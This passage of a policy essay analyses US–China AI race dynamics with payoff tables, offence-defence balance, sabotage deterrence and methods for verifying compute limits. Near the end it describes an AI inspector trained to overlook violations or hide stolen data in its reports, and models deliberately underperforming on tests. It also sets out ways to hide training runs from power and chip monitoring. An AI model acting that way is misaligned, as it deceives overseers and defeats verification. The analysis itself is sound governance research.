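| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

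If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, better tools always help the attacker. An attacker may need only one flaw, so even the best case in the table isn't safe. When each side finds 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes all it finds, the attacker still has a 63% chance of knowing at least one that hasn't been fixed.

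The speed of repairs may therefore matter more than the speed of discovery. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defence. A rival that couldn't break into the Pentagon might still get into hospitals and waterworks, so a state with excellent military defences can still have a lot to fear.

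First-strike incentives also favour attack, because an attacker has a reason to use a secret flaw before the target repairs it. But the political scientist James Fearon notes in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's volume that widespread hacking could make governments more cautious. A general who doesn't know whether the enemy is already inside his systems can't be confident that any complicated operation will work.

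Hacking also affects the AI race directly, because a state that is behind can steal the leader's model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts think spying would make any lead short-lived. If so, both G and L would be smaller than Aschenbrenner assumes. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that theft can also make a weak competitor strong enough to gamble.

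### Disease spreads faster than vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine a record 326 days later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce the time to 100 days. Cases that doubled every five days would still multiply about a millionfold in those 100 days if nothing slowed the spread.

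AI can speed up vaccine design much more than it can speed up trials, manufacturing or distribution to billions of people. Design may also be harder for the defender than for the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model.

Fearon notes that attackers also have problems, because making and spreading a biological weapon on a large scale is difficult and gives the authorities more chances to notice. He also cites a review that found experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. But a pathogen that spreads by itself would be much easier to deliver, and he thinks that in a world of eight billion people, somebody would release one if anybody could.

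Attack is therefore probably cheaper than defence, but that matters less between governments than it seems. An epidemic wouldn't disarm a nuclear rival, and it could spread back to the attacker's own population. Fearon worries more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents, and thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in controlling them. In the worked example, biology may raise H more than L, because a runaway AI system would have no population to protect from disease.

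Some defences work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Better air filters, protective masks and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow an outbreak while scientists develop a vaccine. These defences are hard to use as weapons, though a state that had protected only its own people would have less to fear from starting an epidemic.

### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

Nuclear weapons limit what the winner of an AI race could take from the loser. Some analysts fear that AI could remove this limit by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a single strike could destroy them, or by making missile defence almost perfect. Fearon argues that neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

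A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a superintelligent adviser would struggle to estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder with decoys and random movements. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the defender could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Governments could also protect command systems from hackers by disconnecting them more completely from outside networks.

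Perfect missile defence looks harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with large numbers of decoys, and a state can also deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon mentions smuggling small nuclear devices into the rival's country in advance, and using Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly because of American missile defences.

If he is right, defence still costs less than attack, provided defence means keeping a deterrent. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI boom that made one great power far richer than another wouldn't let it safely conquer the other either. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The poorer side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

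He guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and drones can find them. He makes an exception for surprise attacks. For example, a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began with accurate AI-guided strikes on American forces might succeed before those forces could adapt.

Fearon's argument has a timing problem. New submarine bases and delivery systems take years to build, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to transform warfare very quickly. Fearon can answer that the attacker also has to build factories, train forces and change its plans. A lead would then take time to become useful, but the leader might still move faster than its rival could respond.

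Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Smuggled bombs could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that accepts no orders after launch can't be recalled. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring new risks. He also takes no considered position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so we can't infer q from his case for a low L.

Leaders may fear a disarming first strike even if AI does not make one possible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. A government that wrongly feared such a strike during a crisis would still have a reason to launch its missiles early, so the first-strike balance could shift towards attack.

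### What better defences do to the game

Suppose G is 1, H is 9 and the risk of losing control is 15%. The first row of the table describes a state badly exposed if its rival wins, and the other rows change one or more of the stakes.

| Situation | G | L | H | Risk above which the game is a stag hunt | Trust threshold at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good defences | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10% | 84% |
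| The state is protected | 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 10% | 50% |
| Both states are protected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 | 5% | 24% |
| The state is protected, and runaway AI does less harm | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 20% | none is enough |
| Both states are protected, and runaway AI does less harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 11% | 63% |

A protected state loses much less if it wrongly trusts its rival, so it can hold back even when it sees about an even chance that the rival will race. Protection doesn't change its own temptation to race while its rival holds back. That temptation falls if the rival is protected too, because there is then less to win. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that less decisive races are usually less dangerous.

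Protection against runaway AI has the opposite effect. If it cuts H from 9 to 4, a state facing a 15% risk is back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Many real defences would protect against both hostile governments and runaway AI. A more secure power grid, for example, is harder for either to attack. If a defence halved G, L and H together, the stakes would be lower but every threshold would stay the same, because each depends only on ratios between the three. Restraint becomes easier only if the defence works better against governments than against runaway AI.

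Nuclear deterrence may be the best example of such a defence. A threat to a country's cities restrains the people who govern it, but probably wouldn't restrain an AI system with no cities to lose. If Fearon is right that deterrents will survive, they will keep G and L low but leave H high.

A one-sided shield, by contrast, might protect a state's cities from retaliation as well as from attack, like the missile defences that Jervis discussed. Its owner would then have more to gain by attacking, and the rival would have good reason to call the shield an offensive weapon. If the shield raised its owner's G from 1 to 2, the threshold for racing alone would rise to about 18%, and at a 15% risk the owner would want to race even if its rival had stopped.

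### When safety research makes a race more likely

Better methods of controlling AI reduce q, and in the worked example a fall from 12% to 8% restores the temptation to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same problem, which economists call risk compensation, in a model where the race lasts many rounds.

Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each round they can wait, use the most powerful version they know how to build, or use a weaker version they understand better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by a smaller amount, called the "enmity" between the two states.

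In one illustration the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The results depend on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version.
- Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can afford to wait, and the leader uses a weaker version.
- Above 20%, both wait, and they use a weaker version if the laggard catches up.

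These are the safest outcomes the two states could sustain. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a technology they had not been using. Further improvements would make a disaster less likely, because both states would already be using the technology.

The effect of safety research depends on how hostile the two states are. Very hostile rivals use the most powerful version of an AI system even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer usually reduces the overall risk. Safety research is most likely to increase the overall risk between rivals who are only moderately hostile and would have been careful without it.

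*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training AI with human feedback made models more reliable, and may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous ones. Nobody knows what those laboratories would have released without that training.

None of this makes safety research a mistake. If two states are already racing, a lower risk of catastrophe helps them both. Even if they aren't, restraint might not last. Suppose safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe in a race from 12% to 8% but guarantees a race. Without the research, the states race only if their agreement fails. If the agreement has more than a two-in-three chance of failing, the research still makes a catastrophe less likely, because more than two-thirds of 12% is more than 8%.

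Defence can also make safety progress less likely to undermine restraint. If both states are protected, so that G is 0.5 and L is 0.2, the game is still a stag hunt when the risk falls to 8%. The trust threshold rises from about 32% to 55%, but neither state wants to race if it is sure that the other won't. This is a reason to work on defence and safety together.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made enough progress to reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also work to make less powerful systems safer, which would give states an alternative to the most dangerous ones. Both suggestions are hard to follow. A researcher rarely knows how close a government is to changing its mind, and withholding a safety method could be disastrous if a race is already under way.

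### Favouring defence, and sharing it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc, for defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to build technology that helps them protect themselves without giving one government or company control over everyone else. His examples include secure software, protection from airborne disease and tools for checking information.

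A state can do much of this without its rival's agreement or restraint. For example, it can replace old software and improve the air in public buildings, and it benefits from both even if the race goes ahead.

But governments don't always know which technology is defensive. An AI system that finds security flaws will help hackers as well as the people trying to fix them, and vaccine research can teach people how a virus evades vaccines. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, spreading such tools only partway could also leave everyone worse off, because people would have enough skill to find many flaws but too little money or attention to fix them. A defensive programme would need to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

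Defensive acceleration also wouldn't settle a race to superintelligence by itself. Defences that can stop today's hackers may fail against a system far more capable than any human. Buterin acknowledges that defence might not be enough, and in a 2025 essay he suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. That would require governments to cooperate, which again depends on trust.

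A state can benefit from sharing its defences with a rival. Suppose one state is protected, with L at 0.2 and G at 1, while its rival is exposed, with L at 5, and has less to win, with G at 0.5. At a 15% risk, their trust thresholds are about 50% and 72%. These add up to more than 100%, so racing is the safer choice for the pair. If the protected state shares its defences, both thresholds fall to 24% and restraint becomes the safer choice.

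But if both states race anyway, the one that shared is worse off, with a payoff of −1.22 instead of −1.01. That loss is modest if sharing substantially improves the chance of avoiding a race, but a government that is certain its rival will race has no reason to accept it.

A state that shares repaired software or air filters protects its rival without teaching it much about how to attack. Sharing an AI system that finds software flaws would help the rival both defend and attack. States could share the repairs and keep the system to themselves, although a rival might study the repairs to learn how to attack computers that don't have them yet.

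*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects countries to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. In the paper's model, the bargain can hold without outside enforcement, because the laggard loses access to the shared knowledge if it breaks its promise. But when the prize for being first is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is moderate, and the United States and China might be too close.

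### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. The sabotage could range from hacking that ruins a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter each side from seeking dominance.

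The threat of sabotage could protect a state that restrains alone, because the state could still stop its rival from winning. At a 15% risk, the exposed state in the first row of the table needs 84% confidence in its rival. If each state can sabotage the other's project, and a failed project leaves its builder no worse off, this trust threshold falls to 67% when sabotage works half the time and to 18% when it works 80% of the time.

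The same threat does less to stop a state that wants to race alone. At a 5% risk, racing alone is worth 0.50. A 50% chance of sabotage reduces that to 0.25, which is still better than mutual restraint. To deter the state, sabotage would have to do more than 0.50 of damage beyond the loss of the project, for example by destroying data centres. A more destructive attack is a stronger deterrent, but also more likely to start a war.

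Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that a state can wait until it is attacked before it responds. A state that relies on sabotage has to act earlier, on a guess about what its rival is building and how soon it will finish. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. Fearon thinks decisive new weapons are too unlikely to justify attacking first.

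Mistaken attacks would also make restraint less attractive. If a state sometimes loses legitimate data centres to a nervous rival, mutual restraint is worth less than 0 to it. In the example with a 15% risk and sabotage that works half the time, racing alone is worth −0.25. If mistaken attacks pushed the average value of mutual restraint below that, a state would do better to race.

States could protect their AI projects, but that would weaken the threat of sabotage. Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on these projects: making them hard to destroy, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival or rewarding its restraint. A state that hides its data centres or spreads its work among many sites takes the first approach, but this gives its rival a reason to strike sooner, because the rival becomes less confident that sabotage would work later. The threat of retaliation is also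 a weak deterrent to secret sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible, or even whether its system was sabotaged or simply failed.

The Zero Energy results make cyber sabotage look more practical, but they don't show that it would work against a leading laboratory. The state closest to superintelligence would probably also have the best AI defenders, and a rival's tools might fail when it needed them most. Even a successful attack might delay the project by only a few months if the builder kept copies of its models and still had the people who made them.

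## Can restraint be verified, and can a peaceful AI programme be told from a bid for dominance?

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to guess what the rival is building. Verification could replace some of that guesswork with evidence. It can make a state more confident that its rival is holding back, and it can reveal a violation early enough for the state to respond.

In a stag hunt, the extra confidence may be enough to justify restraint. At a 15% risk of losing control, a state in the worked example should hold back if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure and carries out inspections that would expose a cheat 60% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, its confidence rises to about 71%. A state that started at 30% would need inspections that expose about 75% of cheats. As Katzke and Futerman point out, the confidence a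 state needs is always below 100%, so verification can be enough even when it is far from perfect.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, confidence isn't enough, so verification has to make cheating a bad bet.

### How many violations must a state catch?

Suppose G and L are 1, H is 9 and the risk of losing control is 5%. Racing alone is then worth 0.50 and a mutual race is worth −0.45. Two states agree to restrain, and one secretly starts racing. If its rival doesn't notice, the cheat gets 0.50. If the rival notices at once, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets −0.45 because it has no head start.

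If the rival catches a share s of violations, cheating is worth 0.50(1 − s) − 0.45s. Keeping the agreement is worth 0, so cheating is the worse choice when s is above 0.50/0.95, or about 53%. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the general rule that a rational actor cheats only if the chance of getting caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). If trade sanctions added 0.50 to the penalty, catching about 34% of violations would be enough to deter cheating.

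The threat of a race is credible because a state that has caught its rival racing would rather race too (a payoff of −0.45) than be exploited (−1.40). Verification could therefore keep a sceptical government in an agreement without anyone having to persuade it that AI is more dangerous than it thinks.

Although catching 53% of violations turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, a state still has to be almost certain of its rival's restraint before holding back. If each side catches 70% of violations, the trust threshold falls to 63%, and at 80% it falls to 42%. Detection also helps states already in a stag hunt. At a 15% risk, catching half of all violations cuts the threshold from 63% to 31%, because a state that wrongly trusts its rival has an even chance of finding out in time.

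### Late detection and false alarms

A cheat starts ahead, so the race that follows may be unequal. The next table shows how this advantage changes the calculation at a 5% risk.

| Cheat's chance of winning after detection | Cheat's payoff after detection | Share of violations the rival must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.45 | 53% |
| 60% | −0.26 | 66% |
| 70% | −0.07 | 88% |
| 75% | 0.025 | no share is enough |

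If a head start gives the cheater more than about a 74% chance of winning, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a detection system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

False alarms only slightly reduce the value of keeping the agreement, but they may stop it from lasting. If 10% of honest states face a false accusation that starts a race, keeping the agreement is worth −0.045 instead of 0, and the share of violations a state must catch rises from 53% to 57%. But if the chance of a false alarm is 5% each year, the chance of at least one over ten years is 40%. Governments can answer an alarm with an inspection instead of a race, but a real cheat would use the time this takes to extend its lead.

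Governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and they can't determine this with instruments. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

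### Is a superintelligence project easy to recognise?

Jervis asked whether an observer could tell the means of defence from the means of attack. With AI, the observer may not even be able to tell civilian work from military work. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe this problem along two dimensions, which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI.

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely.
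- **Integration** is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Arms control is most likely to work when a technology has few uses and its military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and do one job. Biotechnology is much harder to control, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting the factory may expose trade secrets. Nuclear technology falls in between. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's other forces.

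Katzke and Futerman accept that military AI is generally hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and that AI is widely integrated into the economy. They argue that a superintelligence project would not be hard to identify, because it would need the very largest data centres, full of recognisable chips, and that no economy depends on superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping military AI out of the buildings it opens to inspectors.

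The first part of this argument concerns the size of training runs, which is weak evidence of their purpose. A company training its next coding assistant may use the same chips and much the same methods as a government seeking dominance. The company may not know in advance how capable the result will be. A treaty can avoid the question of purpose by banning every training run above a certain size, whoever carries it out. Inspectors then measure computation, which is easier than judging intentions. But such a ban also stops harmless projects, and it works only while dangerous systems need large runs. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make control harder.

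The claim about integration is weaker, because the data centres that could produce superintelligence are part of the economy, even if superintelligence itself may not be. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore fits a separate, purpose-built project much better than one that grows out of an existing AI industry. Building on existing industry is the easier way for either the United States or China to start.

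### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

A state may keep inspectors out even if it doesn't plan to cheat, because what they learn could help a rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that might arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. In their model, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would do better to use the information to attack or to arm itself.

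If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase access until detection was likely enough to deter cheating, which would never require certainty. But if deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible. The model makes the optimistic assumption that monitoring never produces false alarms, though it can miss violations.

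Coe and Vaynman think Iraq was in this position before the 2003 war. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, because spies could check the limits without inspections. But they failed to agree on comprehensive limits, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses.

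Inspectors of an AI programme might see the methods that countries are racing to develop. By checking a training run, they could learn how a leading laboratory works, where a country's computing bottlenecks are and which sites serve its security agencies. An inspector who took home a better training method would give his own country a greater chance of winning a race, and so more reason to start one.

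Katzke and Futerman think states would tolerate some leaks because an agreement on superintelligence would be so valuable. That is plausible for a government that fears losing control of AI, but a government sceptical of that risk would value the agreement less and fear the leaks just as much. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can lead a state that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

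### Finding the chips

Inspectors can only visit data centres they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, preventing unmonitored actors from getting new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system shrinks.

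New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track every chip from the factory onwards and stop production if tracking failed. They could also cut the power to a monitored data centre if they couldn't establish what it was doing.

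Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips already in circulation to the companies that owned them. It could place only 15% of the total in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. That leaves a lot of room for cheating. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Even a register that covered 99% of the world's chips would miss ten times that number.

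Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, without the other side's permission. They are reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, separates such "national technical means" from methods that need the suspected country's approval and methods that need rules about hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three co-authors, borrows a rule from the treaty that limited missile defences, under which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors.

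### Hiding a training run in small pieces

A cheat could avoid detection by satellite by spreading its chips across many ordinary buildings. In normal training, thousands of chips in one place share their results after every step. In distributed training, each group of chips, or "island", works on its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Parshall finds that distributed training adds little to the total computing needed unless there are many islands with restricted memory and slow connections.

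Islands still need electricity, so a utility may be able to detect them. Scher's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. An island of that size draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and runs day and night, unlike most businesses. If a cheat bypasses the meter, the utility can still compare the power entering a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at perhaps 4,000 sites that each drew about as much power as a 16-chip island. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by using this method.

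An island inside a factory or a large office that already uses a lot of power is much harder to detect. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could each hide a 16-chip island and calculates how many random inspections would be needed to find at least one.

| Size of the secret run (operations) | Hidden 16-chip islands | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
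|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more islands, and each one is another chance for inspectors to find the run. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year. The figures assume that inspectors never overlook an island and that the host uses at least five times as much power as the island. If cheats chose only much larger hosts, the figure in the middle row would rise to about 6,700.

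A 53% chance of detection requires far fewer inspections than a 95% chance. For the run of 10²⁶ operations, the same arithmetic gives about 670 a year over two years. But finding an island after two years may be too late. A 53% chance of finding it within three months would require inspections at a rate of about 5,400 a year.

Better algorithms make the inspectors' job harder. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If a treaty slowed progress to the 50% a year that Parshall assumes, the same drop would take nearly six years. A limit on computing therefore needs regular tightening, and each tightening brings more businesses under inspection. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would raise the inspectors' workload from 2,649 visits a year to 24,112.

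Parshall assumes honest data from the American grid and leaves out off-grid generators. The method is promising for a government that wants to stop its own companies from cheating, but it would do much less to expose a cheating government that controls the electricity records.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. The two use power differently. During training, the chips compute hard and then slow down to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even when its pace changes. The method needs only a simple power meter outside the operator's control.

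In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

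These detection rates are well above 53%, and the method reaches them within a day, while a cheat's head start is still small. But Kimpson and colleagues haven't tried it on a real data centre, and it also responds to any work with a similar rhythm. The full-day test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a thousand honest data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. Inspectors would need a quick way to check each alarm.

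A chip could also report its own work. Some of the newest AI chips support confidential computing, which lets an owner run a program on private data and prove to others which program ran without revealing the data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think this could support verification, but they expect that adding new reporting features to chips would take years. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and a rival can't check a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it.

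They see more promise in separate devices that both sides can examine, such as monitors on the cables between chips. Making these doesn't require the most advanced factories, and a focused effort might produce them within several months. Each device would record a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data's contents without revealing them. The inspected state would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.

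Nobody has built this system. Harack and colleagues give these estimates of what states could verify:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reached these conclusions while assuming that distributed training would work well and that algorithms might improve quickly, so the "yes" for data centres doesn't depend on solving those problems. They say any of this would still require political will.

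### Inspectors, insiders and spies

The verification methods that are ready soonest rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside chips, monitors on their network connections, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using these three with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

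Secret projects need a lot of people. Parshall estimates that 130 hidden islands would keep one or two technicians busy full-time, and electricians, internet providers and the staff of the host buildings might notice something too. If 75 people knew about a project and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 53%. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and people who fear the same punishment are likely to stay silent together.

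Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technical verification methods that don't work yet. This would let governments start sooner, but it worsens the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. An inspector walking through a laboratory sees much more than whether it is complying, whereas a power meter records only one number. States therefore have to risk more secrets when the verification technology is less mature.

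### Secret use inside a laboratory

A limit on training could miss some of the most important activity. A company could train a model within the limit, never release it, and set thousands of copies to work on improving AI. Tests of the company's public products wouldn't reveal this. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter wouldn't detect it either, because their method treats running a finished model as innocent. Daley adds that giving a model more computing power while it runs can produce new abilities without another training run.

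Inspectors would therefore also have to account for how a data centre uses its chips after training. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, states would check that declared models produced their declared outputs and that the records left out no computing time. But the same chips may be serving millions of customers, so inspectors would have to handle far more private data. A state might accept a meter that detects forbidden training but refuse a system that examines everything its AI does.

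### Could AI do the inspecting?

Arms controllers have previously used machines that reveal the answer to only one question. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads.

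Software may be able to do something similar for AI. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. This shows that willing partners can make such checks today, but Harack warns that confidential computing wasn't designed to withstand an attack by a great power and might not protect state secrets from the United States or China.

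In principle, the program could itself be an AI system. It could read a rival's code and training records inside a sealed computer, report whether the rival had broken the rules, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. But both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, and neither could examine a large neural network as thoroughly as an ordinary program. The side that supplied it might have trained it to overlook certain violations or to hide stolen information in its reports.

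AI also makes harmless-looking data more revealing. Daley warns that a rival could combine a series of simple compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. States may respond by sharing less, which increases doubt about their compliance and leads rivals to demand more access. Daley wants governments to test how much information each verification method leaks before they negotiate. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a whole verification system that a hostile state is trying to exploit.

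A more ambitious idea is to inspect the AI system itself for its goals. If outsiders could read these from a model's internal workings, they might be able to tell a peaceful system from a dangerous one without guessing from the size of its data centre. Researchers can't do this yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says that methods for studying the inside of neural networks aren't mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept. Testing a model's behaviour isn't a full substitute, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which Harack and colleagues list as an open challenge.

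Even from a perfect test of whether people could control an AI system, a worried state could learn only that its rival's AI was unlikely to escape, which would lower q. The test wouldn't reduce the state's worry about L, because a government that wanted to dominate others would also want an AI that reliably obeyed it. To be reassured, the state would need evidence that the system would refuse an order to attack, and that its owner couldn't secretly retrain it to comply.
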